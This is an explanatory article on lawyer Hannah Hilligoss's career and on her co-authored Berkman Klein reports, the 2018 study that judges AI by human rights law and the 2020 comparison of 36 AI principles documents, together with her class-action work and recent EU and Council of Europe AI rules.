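# Hannah Hilligoss: her career and her work on AI, human rights and AI principles

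## Hilligoss's career, from Harvard research staff to consumer and privacy law

Hannah Hilligoss is an associate at Edelson PC, a Chicago law firm that brings class actions for consumers. Before training as a lawyer, she was on the staff of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. She is known in AI policy for two reports she co-wrote there. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (September 2018), by Filippo Raso, Hilligoss, Vivek Krishnamurthy, Christopher Bavitz and Levin Kim, judges AI systems by the standards of human rights law. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Fjeld, Achten, Hilligoss and colleagues, compares 36 AI principles documents. Readers have downloaded it about 31,000 times from SSRN, an online library of research papers.

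Human rights law consists of the treaties, official interpretations and court rulings that set out what states owe to individuals. A state that ratifies the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, for example, takes on a legal duty to respect privacy, free expression and many other rights. A United Nations committee publishes interpretations of that treaty, and regional courts such as the European Court of Human Rights decide complaints under separate treaties. An AI principles document is a published statement by a government, company or other body about how AI should be built and used. Its publisher usually takes on no new legal duty.

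### On the staff at Harvard

The Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab led the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, a research program on how societies should handle AI. Berkman Klein also houses Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic, where law students do free legal work on technology for clients.

Hilligoss was on the staff of the Berkman Klein Center by October 2018, when the center called her a program coordinator in its announcement of *It's not enough for AI to be "ethical"* (2018). This short article, by Krishnamurthy, Hilligoss and Raso, argues for bringing human rights into debates about AI ethics. An undated entry in the center's *Alumni* list gives her job as project coordinator at the Cyberlaw Clinic. These may have been successive jobs or two names for the same one.

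On June 7, 2019, the clinic's blog published the first public account of the principles project, *Introducing the Principled Artificial Intelligence Project* (2019), under Hilligoss's username, hhilligoss. By January 2020, the date on the finished study, she was a former Senior Project Coordinator and was studying for a J.D., the standard American law degree, at Harvard Law School. The SSRN entry for Fjeld and colleagues still lists her under both the center and the law school.

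According to Edelson's profile of her, Hilligoss also worked at the center against algorithmic discrimination in hiring and criminal justice, where software scores or sorts people in ways that disadvantage some groups. The profile does not name any report, tool or article from that work. The criminal justice work would fit Algorithms and Justice, a project the center ran on courts' use of algorithms, but the center's short description of the project does not mention her. For now, the only source for the claim is the firm's profile, which also serves to attract clients.

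Credit for the two reports is hard to divide. The June 2019 post went out from Hilligoss's account, but it uses "we" and "our" throughout and lists Jessica Fjeld, the lead author of the 2020 study, as the contact for questions. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020), Fjeld recalls that in early 2018 she was hearing about new AI principles "every other day", collecting them in browser tabs and printouts, and wanted a standard for comparing them. By her account, the idea was Fjeld's, and Hilligoss helped carry it out and introduced it to the public.

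The order of names is little help in judging how much Hilligoss contributed to either report. The 2020 study lists Fjeld first and the other four authors alphabetically (Achten, Hilligoss, Nagy, Srikumar), so her third place is not evidence of her share of the work. The 2018 report does not list its authors alphabetically, and she comes second of five, but this is only weak evidence of a large contribution because policy reports follow no fixed rule for ordering names. An argument in either report therefore belongs to all five of its authors unless another document ties it to one of them.

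### Law school

Hilligoss graduated cum laude from Harvard Law School, according to Edelson. She was a student editor of the *American Journal of Law and Equality* and sat on the Public Interest Committee of the Women's Law Association. She also went back to the Cyberlaw Clinic, this time as a student, and worked on three matters there:

- She advised an email newsletter that fights disinformation on how to answer a letter demanding that it stop. The sender alleged violations of the Lanham Act, the federal statute on trademarks and false advertising.
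- She drafted an amicus brief, a filing by an outsider to a case, in which a large non-governmental organization opposed national digital identity laws.
- She helped a documentary filmmaker sort other people's footage into clips he could use without permission, under the copyright doctrine of fair use, and clips he had to license.

The brief on digital identity is the closest of the three to her earlier work because it also concerned a technology's effect on people's rights. The firm does not name the client or the court.

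She may also have spent the summer of 2020 at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group in San Francisco. EFF lists a Hannah Hilligoss among its interns for that summer, but it gives only names for that year, not schools, so the match is likely but unconfirmed.

### Practice at Edelson

The earliest dated record of Hilligoss at Edelson is from the start of 2024. She practices consumer protection and privacy law, and the firm credits her with a part in cases about online casinos, toxic chemicals, a data breach and the sale of personal profiles. In most of them she was one lawyer on a team, and some began long before she could have joined the firm.

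**Neddo v. Monsanto.** From the 1930s to the late 1970s, the old Monsanto Company was the only commercial maker of polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), toxic chemicals that other manufacturers put into caulk and fluorescent light fittings. Congress banned the manufacture of PCBs in 1979, but the caulk and fittings stayed in school buildings and the chemicals leaked into the air. In September 2023, Amber Neddo sued in the federal court in Vermont on behalf of her three children, who had attended the Cabot School, and of everyone who had studied or worked at 26 contaminated schools. According to the complaint, *Neddo v. Monsanto Company et al* (2023), the air at Cabot held 210 nanograms of PCBs per cubic meter. Vermont's threshold for action is 30 nanograms for pre-kindergarten children, 60 for pupils up to sixth grade and 100 for older pupils and adults.

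Neddo wanted Monsanto to pay for medical checks that would catch cancer and other illnesses early. Negligence law normally requires an actual injury before anyone can recover money. Vermont made an exception in a statute that took effect on July 1, 2022. Under it, a person who is not yet ill can sue whoever owns or runs a large facility, such as a factory, if a toxic substance was "released" from it. The person has to prove six things:

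1. exposure at a rate significantly above the general population's;
2. that the substance is a proven toxic one;
3. that the exposure came from wrongful conduct by the defendant;
4. a higher risk of serious disease as a result;
5. a medical need for checks that other people do not need;
6. that safe checks exist at a reasonable cost.

Monsanto asked the federal judge to dismiss the suit, and the judge sent the disputed points of state law to the Vermont Supreme Court. Federal courts can do this when a state statute is new and unclear (Kruska, *Mootness and Monsanto*, 2025). The state court ruled on December 12, 2025, a date inferred from Bloomberg Government's *Monsanto May be Sued Under Vermont Exposure Law, Court Says* (2025).

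The parties first disagreed about the word "released". Monsanto had made its PCBs in Alabama and Illinois and sold them to other companies, and it argued that only a discharge directly from a facility into Vermont's environment was a release. Justice Waples, who wrote the opinion (Waples (2025), in *Neddo v. Monsanto Company*), rejected this. The statute defines a release as "any act or omission" that lets a toxic substance enter air, land or water, and it does not include the word "directly". The sale was an act that eventually let PCBs into the schools' air, so it was a release. The legislative history supported this reading. A committee member had asked the lawyer who helped draft the bill whether it could reach businesses outside the state. He answered that it possibly could, and the legislature left the wording unchanged.

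Neddo's side lost on whether the statute covers exposure before its enactment, a point that may matter a great deal. Her lawyers argued that the statute only wrote down a remedy Vermont's courts would already have granted, relying on a federal judge's prediction in an earlier pollution case. Waples answered that a federal court's prediction does not establish state law. No Vermont court had ever granted monitoring to people without an injury, so the statute created a new right, and new rights do not apply retroactively unless the legislature clearly provides for it. The legislature had done so in the same act for a provision on cleanup costs. People therefore cannot use the statute for earlier exposure. However, Monsanto cannot defend itself on the ground that it stopped selling PCBs in the 1970s, because the right to sue arises from the exposure, not the sale.

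Neddo had defined her class as everyone who attended or worked at the schools, with no cut-off date. After this ruling, people who left before July 2022 seem to have no claim under the statute, though Kruska notes that they may still have other kinds of claim. The case went back to the federal court, where the plaintiffs still have to prove all six elements.

Hilligoss's exact role in the case is unclear. The opinion lists five lawyers for the plaintiff, two from a Vermont firm and three from Edelson, and she is the last of the three. It does not record who wrote the briefs or argued the case. Two other Edelson lawyers signed the original complaint. Edelson accurately describes her as litigating "issues of first impression", meaning questions no court had decided before. The whole team shares responsibility for the mixed result.

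In October 2023 the public learned that a hacker had taken customer data from 23andMe, a company that sells genetic tests. In *Attorney General Bonta Sues Chrome Holding Co.*, which announced California's own suit against the company under its new name, state attorney general Rob Bonta said the breach affected nearly 7 million users. Edelson's case, *Melvin v. 23andMe*, dates from January 26, 2024, according to Law360's *Melvin et al v. 23andMe, Inc* (2024). Top Class Actions' news report on the filing, *Melvin, et al. v. 23andMe Inc* (2024), lists Hilligoss last among six Edelson lawyers.

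Her clients alleged that the hacker had compiled lists of more than 1 million Jewish customers and 350,000 Chinese customers and offered them on the dark web, and that 23andMe knew this and never told the people on the lists. They also alleged that the company delayed its warnings so it could first add arbitration terms, which make it harder for customers to sue. By then, Top Class Actions reported, 23andMe had sent a letter blaming customers for failing to update their passwords.

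Dozens of firms can sue over one data breach, and a judge then chooses which lawyers will lead the combined case. In April 2024, Edelson applied to lead the 23andMe data breach case. It argued that plaintiffs should have more say in choosing their lawyers, because the "old way of litigating" privacy cases produced "anemic settlements" that mostly benefited lawyers, according to Law360 (2024). At least one other group of lawyers made a rival bid the same day, according to *Privacy class action firms jockey for control of 23andMe data breach claims*. On June 5, 2024, Judge Edward Chen instead appointed three lawyers from other firms, including Cari Laufenberg of Keller Rohrback, which announced her appointment in *Cari Laufenberg appointed Co-Lead in 23andMe data security breach MDL*.

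The combined case led to a $30 million settlement in September 2024, and Chen gave it preliminary approval on December 4, according to HarrisMartin's *Federal Judge Preliminarily Approves Settlement in 23andMe Data Breach MDL* (2024). Neither Edelson nor Hilligoss led the side that reached the settlement. In its profile of Hilligoss, Edelson says only that she "advocated for class-centered approaches" to choosing counsel, which fairly describes the unsuccessful bid.

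Some states give people a right of publicity, which is a legal right to control the commercial use of their name and identity. Lawyers have used these laws to sue websites that sell profiles of private individuals. They typically argue that a free preview of someone's profile is an advertisement for the site's paid service, and that the person never agreed to appear in it. Edelson says one such case, *Ramos v. ZoomInfo*, against a company that sells people's work contact details, settled for about $30 million. The firm also lists smaller settlements of $10 million from Instant Checkmate and $2.6 million from CheckPeople, and reports that class members in such cases received hundreds of dollars each.

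The firm won these sums, and her own share in that work is unknown. Docket numbers date the Instant Checkmate suit to 2019, the year she introduced the principles project on the clinic's blog, and the ZoomInfo and CheckPeople suits to 2021. Her share is also unclear in the largest figure on her profile, more than $651 million recovered from "social casinos", which are apps that sell virtual chips for games of chance. The firm says she "contributed" to those cases, and the two it cites as examples began in 2018, when she was a coordinator at Harvard. Three suits against "sweepstakes" casinos began in 2025, while she was at the firm.

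The ten lead defendants on her law firm profile are a chemical company, a genetic testing company, casino operators and sellers of personal data. None is an AI developer. Law firms choose which cases to list, so the profile doesn't show whether she has ever appeared in a suit against an AI company, and neither do the firm's other cases.

Searches under her name have found no statement on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or on the risk that AI could cause a catastrophe, though she may well have views on both.

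## The 2018 report's case for judging AI by human rights law

The Government of Canada sponsored *Artificial Intelligence & Human Rights* (Raso, Hilligoss and colleagues, 2018), the first of Hilligoss's two reports, with support from staff at its foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada. The report states that its views are the authors' alone and not those of Canada or the Berkman Klein Center. The ministry had drafted its own strategy paper on AI, human rights and foreign policy, which the report cites as one of two significant early documents on the subject.

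They argue that the debate on AI ethics should expand to include human rights law. In 2018 much of that debate appealed to values, which left open whose values count and who decides when they conflict. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which sets technical standards, wanted AI aligned with "our defined values and ethical principles". France and India had each published a paper of more than 100 pages on national AI strategy that barely mentioned human rights.

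Raso and colleagues argue that human rights law does better on both points because states have already agreed on its norms. It also gives companies, governments and campaigners a shared language, and it has working courts and UN committees.

The 2018 report takes a legal approach and counts something as a human right if it appears in one of three documents. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 lists the rights but is not a treaty. Two covenants of 1966 turned the list into binding duties. The duties in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights apply immediately. Under the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which covers work, health and education, states are to realize the rights progressively, as their resources allow. The report calls this framework "universally accepted", which is too strong, because the United States, where many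 of the report's examples come from, has never ratified the second covenant.

### Measuring AI against what came before

Courts, banks and schools affected people's rights long before they bought any software. Raso and colleagues think that other writers pay too little attention to this, and so credit or blame AI for effects that were already there. In their view the mistake feeds the extreme claims of optimists and pessimists alike. They propose a method with two steps:

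1. **Establish the starting point.** Describe how the institution affects rights without AI, for better and worse, and whether the people it wrongs can get redress. If an older automated tool already does the job, it belongs to the starting point.
2. **Identify the change.** Ask what is different once AI comes in. If the institution respects rights better than before, AI's effect is positive, even if the institution still violates rights. If it respects them less, the effect is negative.

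Suppose a court wrongly jails one defendant in ten, both before and after it adopts a scoring program. The court has a serious human rights problem, but the program did not cause it. If the figure falls to one in twelve, the program has helped, although the court still wrongly jails many people.

The report traces AI's effects to at least three sources. The first is training data, since biased data can produce a biased system. The second is the designers' choices, such as which outcome the system should optimize and which facts it may consider. An assessor can examine both sources before launch. The third is the system's interaction with the world around it, and some of those effects may go undetected even after launch.

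The method needs information that companies often keep secret, so Raso and colleagues worked from published material and drew "reasonable inferences" about likely effects. They focused on the rights they thought each use affected most, a choice they call "subjective by its very nature". They give no rule for weighing a gain in one right against a loss in another, so the method produces a list of effects for each use but no overall judgment.

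They applied it to six ways institutions were already using AI: criminal risk assessment, credit scoring, medical diagnosis, content moderation, hiring and essay scoring. "AI" here means any system that automates decisions people used to make, including older programs that follow fixed rules. Raso and colleagues left out artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that could do any task as well as a person, because they wanted to study effects that were already visible. They also left out self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, which other researchers had studied more closely.

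### Criminal risk assessment

A criminal risk assessment estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime. Officials use it when deciding whom to hold before trial, how long a sentence should be, and whom to release on parole.

Statisticians began looking for predictors of reoffending among parolees in the 1920s, partly to avoid needless imprisonment and limit the effect of human bias. Their work led to scored questionnaires such as the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, which staff with little statistical training fill in. But some items call for judgment, such as whether a person behaves antisocially, so two assessors can score the same person differently.

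The data behind these questionnaires are also flawed. Courts gave long sentences to the people they thought most dangerous, and someone in prison has little chance to reoffend, so the records don't reliably show who was dangerous. Police also target minority communities disproportionately. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada noted that a tool built on data from the majority may not predict well for minorities. Raso and colleagues could not decide whether the older tools helped or harmed defendants' liberty overall. The tools may have improved on judges with almost unlimited discretion, but they also led to harsher sentences for people they wrongly classed as high-risk.

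Newer tools automate the analysis, and some take data directly from government databases instead of questionnaires. Software treats every entry the same way, which removes disagreement between assessors. Machine learning can also adjust the weight of each factor as new data arrive.

The report's best evidence of a benefit is a 2017 study of bail in New York City, led by Jon Kleinberg. It suggested that an algorithm could cut the number of people in pretrial detention by 40% with no rise in crime, or cut crime by 25% by changing who was detained but not how many. Far fewer Black and Hispanic people would be in jail. The study was a proof of concept, however, and doesn't show that any court has achieved these results.

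The report's main evidence of harm concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that some American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica found that its predictions were about equally accurate for Black defendants (63%) and white defendants (59%). But among people who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly classed 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as high-risk. According to the report, other researchers disputed ProPublica's methods.

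This pattern can arise even when a score means the same thing for everyone. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 people, 60% of those with a high score reoffend and 20% of those with a low score do. In the first group 50 people have high scores, and in the second 20 do. The first group contains 60 people who do not reoffend, of whom 20, or one in three, had a high score. The second contains 72, of whom 8, or one in nine, had a high score. When groups reoffend at different rates, no realistic score can satisfy several reasonable definitions of fairness at once. Raso and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan on this conflict.

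Defendants also have trouble challenging a score. Companies guard their formulas and training data as trade secrets, and machine learning can produce results that nobody can reproduce or explain. The report reaches these conclusions, with articles of the Universal Declaration in brackets:

| Right | Likely effect of AI | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Life, liberty and security (3) | Positive | Low-risk defendants, who may spend less time in jail, and the public, if crime falls |
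| Equality and freedom from discrimination (2, 7) | Unclear | Groups with a history of discrimination against them, such as ethnic minorities and the mentally ill |
| Freedom from arbitrary detention (9) | Negative | People whom the tool wrongly classes as high-risk |
| Fair hearing and presumption of innocence (10, 11) | Negative | Defendants who cannot examine or contest their score |
| Privacy (12) | Negative | People whose personal data the system collects |

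The gain in liberty depends on the tools predicting better than people do, and the report notes that researchers had questioned this by 2018.

The analysis also doesn't follow the report's method strictly. It uses the older questionnaires as its baseline, but finds the gain in liberty by comparing software with human judgment. Several of the harms predate AI, since the questionnaires already relied on skewed police data and courts could not meaningfully review their predictions. By its own standard, the report should attribute to AI only what got worse, mainly the secrecy and the unexplainable results.

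### What the six cases have in common

Raso and colleagues conclude that AI already affects the full range of civil, political, economic and social rights, and privacy most of all. They also list equality, free expression, association, assembly and work, and judge that AI's effect on these rights had so far been more negative than positive.

These are judgments from case analysis, not measurements. The ranking of privacy comes from a general argument rather than a comparison of the six cases, where the authors mostly set privacy aside to discuss other rights. AI systems need large amounts of data, which gives their owners a reason to collect more. Removing names does not solve the problem, because a retailer can learn patterns from anonymous sales records and then use them to guess intimate facts about a particular customer. The argument gives a convincing reason to expect harm to privacy,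 but it cannot show that this harm is greater than the others.

The effects are also unequally spread, as in credit scoring. Conventional scores work poorly for people with short credit histories, who in the United States are often immigrants, young adults or members of minorities. AI lenders look at much more information. ZestFinance considered over 3,000 variables, including whether applicants typed in capital letters, and Lenddo claimed to approve 15% more applicants while cutting defaults by 12%. These are the companies' own figures, but if they are right, some people gained access to loans that they had wrongly been refused. Other applicants may lose out because their friends live in poor neighborhoods. Borrowers may also become careful about what they post online or whom they associate with, which would affect their freedom of expression and association.

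A system can also be accurate but unfair, sometimes because the world its data describe is unfair. The report notes that minority tenants in the United States are evicted more often than their finances would predict. A credit file that records these evictions correctly can still pass the unfairness on to every lender who reads it. Designers, users and governments have to correct for this deliberately, because better data would not fix it.

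Essay scoring is the most favorable case. Most students in the world get little individual feedback on their writing, so even crude automated comments could advance the right to education. But the report also notes that one grading program rated an essay by the linguist Noam Chomsky only "fair", and that others gave near-perfect scores to computer-generated nonsense. Raso and colleagues expected software to remain unable to judge the validity of written work for the foreseeable future, but language models could do so within a few years.

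### Due diligence and its limits

The proposed remedy relies on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, states must protect people from abuses by companies and provide effective ways to seek redress. Companies should avoid harming people's rights, try to prevent harm directly linked to their business relationships, and help put right the harm they cause.

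The principles do not have the force of law, so a victim cannot sue under them. In Harvard Law School's *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence on human rights*, Raso says they define companies' obligations "regardless of national law", which describes how companies are expected to act.

The report's central tool is human rights due diligence, a company's continuing work to find, prevent and account for the harm it may do to people's rights. A lender, for example, would check before launch whether its system undervalues people with short credit histories, and correct it if so. It would then keep watching the results and give rejected applicants a way to complain. Raso and colleagues want public policy to ensure, at a minimum, that everyone who builds AI does this. Governments could also require companies to open their training data and results to outside reviewers, or reward them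 for doing so.

They found it "heartening" that many large AI developers already had such processes. Their example is the Global Network Initiative, whose eleven member companies promised due diligence and accepted an independent assessment every two years. That promise covers only free expression and privacy, two of the many rights that the report says AI affects.

The report describes where due diligence may fail. Many young companies do not know that anyone expects it of them, and their products can spread quickly. A developer may also sell a general tool without knowing what data the customer will feed into it. Some effects are impossible to foresee, so due diligence has to continue after launch.

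Redress is even harder, because courts and company grievance mechanisms work best when a few people suffer serious harm, while AI can do a little harm to many people. The report gives the example of a loan applicant whom seven lenders refuse and three accept. Some of the seven discriminated, but the applicant has little reason to suspect it. Proving it would require costly experts and access to a secret algorithm, and the compensation might be very small. Probably nobody would bring a claim over something less important than a loan.

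The Guiding Principles also give companies little help with economic and social rights. If an AI system puts thousands of people out of work, it burdens their right to work, but the principles don't make clear what, if anything, the company should do. Raso and colleagues leave such questions to governments because, when a system helps some people and harms others, only democratic institutions can legitimately decide which distribution is fair. Governments should also provide redress for harm from their own algorithms, and for harm that private complaint systems cannot handle.

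Human rights law can help identify who gains and who loses from an AI system, but by the report's own account, many of the hardest trade-offs between them have to be settled through politics.

### Legal duties in late 2026

The EU's AI Act, passed after the 2018 report, will require a fundamental rights impact assessment before an organization first uses certain high-risk AI systems. This duty, set out in Article 27, does not apply yet, and no known source traces it to the report. It covers public bodies, providers of public services and some users of credit and insurance systems, according to *Interactive tools for EU AI Act compliance* (2026), from the compliance website Agent Liability. Of the report's six uses of AI, credit scoring is the clearest fit. A private employer that screens job applicants with AI seems to fall outside the duty.

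The duty was due to start on August 2, 2026. In July the European Union postponed the rules for this class of high-risk system to December 2, 2027, saying that technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Systems on the market before the new date can avoid the high-risk rules unless their makers substantially change the systems. *The AI Omnibus* (2026) explains that public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to comply under a separate transitional rule. The paper, which European Digital Rights (EDRi) wrote with eight other campaign groups, opposes the whole amendment.

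The amendment also lets organizations reuse parts of the data protection assessments they carry out. EDRi accepts this where the two assessments overlap, but fears that some organizations will submit only the data protection assessment. It argues that most data protection assessments focus on data security in practice, and that harm to rights can come from automation itself or from non-personal data.

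The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI and human rights for signature on September 5, 2024. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members, according to the legal journal eucrim. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada. Only the EU has ratified the treaty, which it did on May 15, 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

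The EU is not a Council of Europe member, so the treaty still needs all three of the ratifications required from members, and four more in total. The database's latest entry dates from June 2026, and no later ratification has been found. The EU has declared that it will apply the treaty to private companies through the AI Act, so postponing the Act's high-risk rules also postpones part of what the treaty would require of companies in the EU.

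## What the 2020 study found in 36 sets of AI principles

In 2018, Raso, Hilligoss and their co-authors objected that appeals to AI ethics leave open whose values count. Hilligoss's second report, the 2020 study, examines what those appeals contained and how far AI principles documents agree.

In the June 2019 post that introduced the project, hhilligoss asked whether the documents were "wildly divergent" or had enough in common to suggest that shared norms were forming. A second question was whether framing the principles as ethics or as human rights law changed their content.

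### Choosing and coding the documents

No complete register of AI principles existed, so Fjeld and colleagues used their own judgment to choose prominent documents from a variety of authors, and they acknowledge that the sample is therefore subjective. Thirteen of the 36 documents came from government bodies, eight from the private sector and five from civil society groups. The other ten came from groups such as intergovernmental organizations and coalitions of companies and campaigners.

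The team collected up to 80 facts about each document, including its author, date, intended audience and geographical scope. They also recorded each principle it contained. They identified 47 different principles in all and grouped them into eight themes.

If a company's document promised to test its software for bias and to delete a customer's data on request, it would count toward two of the eight themes. Testing for bias comes under a principle on preventing discrimination, which is part of the fairness theme, and deleting data comes under a right to erasure, which is part of privacy.

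### The eight themes

| Theme | What its principles ask for | Principles in the theme | Documents out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and non-discrimination | Systems that avoid bias and include the people they affect | 6 | 36 (100%) |
| Privacy | Protection of personal data and some control over its use | 8 | 35 (97%) |
| Accountability | Audits, legal liability and redress | 10 | 35 (97%) |
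| Transparency and explainability | Openness about where AI is in use and how it reaches its results | 8 | 34 (94%) |
| Safety and security | Systems that work as intended and resist attack | 4 | 29 (81%) |
| Professional responsibility | Accuracy, integrity and foresight from the people who build AI | 5 | 28 (78%) |
| Human control of technology | Human review of important decisions | 3 | 25 (69%) |
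| Promotion of human values | Benefit to society and wide access to the technology | 3 | 25 (69%) |

A document counts as covering a theme if it includes at least one of the theme's principles. The safety and security theme has four: safety, security, security by design and predictability. A document that asks only for protection against hackers counts the same as one that includes all four. The theme's share is therefore 81% (29 of the 36 documents), regardless of how many of the four principles each document includes. The study's chart does show this difference, because the size of each dot reflects how much of a theme a document covers.

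The same rule makes it hard to compare themes. A document can qualify for accountability in ten ways but for human control in only three, and the themes with the fewest principles have the lowest shares. The way the team sorted the principles may partly explain those low shares. The influence could also run the other way, since writers who said a lot about accountability gave the team more principles to tell apart.

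A second count suggests that the percentages depend on how principles are grouped. In *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, Rudschies, Schneider and Simon analyzed 40 guidelines from 2016 to 2019 and treated accountability as a single principle, while the Harvard study grouped ten principles under that theme. They found accountability in 75% of their documents, compared with 97% in the Harvard study. For human control, a narrow theme in the Harvard study, the two figures are almost the same (70% and 69%).

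The 100% figure for fairness also shows less agreement than it seems to. The theme covers equality, representative data and inclusive design as well as the prevention of bias, so two documents can both count without sharing a single principle. Even documents that promise "fairness" may mean different things by it, and reasonable definitions can conflict, as the dispute over COMPAS scores showed.

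### Is there a "normative core"?

Fjeld's team noticed that the documents covering all eight themes tended to be more recent. They took this as a sign that the conversation was "beginning to converge", and suggested that the themes may be the "normative core" of AI principles, the part that most people writing such documents now accept.

Two of the later documents have the same text. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI principles in May 2019, and the G20 group of large economies adopted them a month later. The study counts them as two documents, which has little effect on the overall shares. If the shared text counted once, for example, the share of documents mentioning human rights would fall from 23 of 36 (64%) to 22 of 35 (63%). The double counting matters more for the trend over time, because the same text counts twice among the recent documents.

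The G20's decision also shows that principles can converge because governments adopt an existing text. Those governments agree with the text in a sense, but they did not reach the same conclusions independently. Anyone who wrote principles in 2019 could first read those from 2017 and 2018, and covering the same topics as everyone else is an easy way to avoid criticism. The trend is probably real within this sample, but it could reflect shared convictions or borrowing from earlier documents.

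A larger sample shows less agreement. The 2020 study refers readers to a more complete survey by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), who gathered 84 documents and recorded how they found each one, for instance through a web search or by following citations. Justice and fairness appeared in 68 of the 84 (81%), and privacy in only 47 (56%). The two studies' categories differ somewhat, so their figures are not exactly comparable, but the near-unanimity on privacy in the 2020 study seems to reflect its choice of 36 documents and the breadth of its privacy theme. Jobin and colleagues also found that documents naming the same principle differed on what it meant, why it mattered and how to carry it out.

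Fjeld and colleagues limit their claim to convergence among "the communities responsible for the development of these documents", which leaves out most of the people whom AI affects. They warn that a document with more themes is not necessarily better, because a company's rules for its own engineers and a national strategy serve different purposes. They also call principles "a starting place for governance, not an end". Given those limits, "normative core" is a fair name for the topics that prominent writers of AI principles had come to expect one another to cover by 2019, but not for a settled standard of conduct.

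### References to human rights

Of the 36 documents, 23 (64%) mention human rights, and five use international human rights as their overall framework.

Private companies mentioned human rights more often than governments did. VentureBeat reported in January 2020 that seven of the eight private sector documents and four of the five from civil society refer to human rights, compared with only six of the 13 from government bodies. VentureBeat found the companies' figure encouraging, but a company can easily add such a reference, and eight documents is a very small sample. Rudschies and colleagues found human rights in only five of 12 private sector documents from roughly the same years.

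The number of documents found to refer to human rights also changed during the Harvard project. The June 2019 post reported draft results from 32 documents and said that "just under half" referred to human rights, which means 15 at most. The final study counted 23 out of 36. The four extra documents could have raised the count to only 19, so the team must also have replaced some of the original documents or classified some of them differently. It is unclear which it did. The eight themes were the same in the draft and the final study.

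### Safety, human control and the long term

The safety theme mostly concerns ordinary engineering. Under its principles, a system should do what its makers intend, behave predictably and keep intruders out. The human control theme covers human review of automated decisions, the chance to opt out of them, and general statements that people should stay in charge. It would apply, for example, to a bank customer who wants a person to review a refused loan. Whether people could still correct or shut down a very capable AI system is a different problem, and none of the eight themes is devoted to it.

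Long-term effects are not a separate theme but one of the five principles under professional responsibility, along with accuracy, responsible design, scientific integrity and consultation with affected groups. This grouping treats them as something a conscientious developer thinks about during design.

The Asilomar AI Principles, one of the 36 documents, go much further. They came out of a 2017 conference that the Future of Life Institute organized for AI researchers and others. They call for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks" in proportion to their expected impact, and for strict controls on systems that could repeatedly improve or copy themselves. Counting by theme groups these demands with mild requests to think ahead, so the 81% figure for safety doesn't show how many authors were worried about catastrophe.

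The same caution applies to "alignment", because a government can say that AI should align with human values without having a view on alignment as a technical problem. In Rudschies and colleagues' sample, 13 of 14 documents from public bodies said that AI should align with human, societal or ethical values, compared with six of 12 from private companies and four of 14 from experts.

### What a count of principles leaves out

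Rudschies and colleagues argue that ranking principles by frequency hides the ones people disagree about. Freedom is their clearest example. Ten of the 14 public bodies and nine of the 14 expert groups in their sample named it as a principle, but none of the 12 companies did. It appears in 19 of 40 documents, or 47.5%, short of a majority. Without the companies, it would have appeared in 19 of 28, or 68%, about the same share as human control and human values, two of the Harvard study's eight themes. Whether a value looks like part of the consensus can therefore depend on which kinds of organizations wrote the documents in the sample.

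Rudschies and colleagues make a similar point about sustainability, which most public bodies in their sample named but almost no companies did. People frequently asked Fjeld and colleagues why the environment was not more prominent in the 2020 study. They replied that they were "sensitive to" AI's environmental impact but had not found enough about it in the documents to make it a theme. Rudschies and colleagues quote this reply as an example of the problem, since a value can be important before most authors accept it.

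The reply is good as far as the counting goes, because a map of what documents contain would be much less useful if its makers added what they thought should be there. Fjeld's team also suggested that others study how groups of authors differ, and Rudschies and colleagues did so. Their count largely supported the earlier one. All the Harvard themes appeared in more than 60% of the 40 documents, while some shorter lists had left out principles that most documents contained. But the criticism is a fair objection to the phrase "normative core" if readers take it to mean the values that matter most.

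Later mappings have mostly been larger. In *Worldwide AI ethics*, Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023) reviewed 200 documents from 37 countries and sorted their contents into 17 principles. Most of the documents promoted privacy, transparency and accountability, according to Nanowerk's *Researchers measure global consensus over the ethical use of AI*. These are also three of the four most common themes in the Harvard study. Very few of the documents mentioned truthfulness, intellectual property or children's rights. The number of principles researchers find depends heavily on how finely they divide them. Jobin and colleagues found 11 in 84 documents, while Fjeld's team found 47 in 36.

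The biggest recent effort counts risks instead of principles. By April 2026, researchers at the MIT AI Risk Initiative and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had mapped more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents, as described in CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026). A language model scores each document from 1 to 3 on each of 24 kinds of risk. Good coverage requires specific references and several sentences of description, according to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026).

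This scoring addresses a weakness of the 2020 study by distinguishing a passing mention of safety from a full treatment. But the MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the language model tends to find coverage where there is little, and that most of the documents are American, many of them proposals that never became law. An earlier version, the *AI Governance Map*, found a strong emphasis on the safety of models. Safety ranked fifth of eight in the 2020 study, but the two projects sort different kinds of documents into different categories, so comparing them can't show whether safety has gained ground.

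### Agreement on words and changes in practice

A more basic objection is that agreement on principles changes little. Munn, in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, calls AI principles meaningless because people dispute what they require, isolated because the industry and its training largely ignore ethics, and toothless because companies face no consequences for breaking them. The 2020 study cannot rebut this because it is a count of what documents promise and has no data on what anyone did afterwards. Corrêa and colleagues' review gives the objection some support, since most of its 200 documents contained no practical method for carrying out their principles and no call for binding law.

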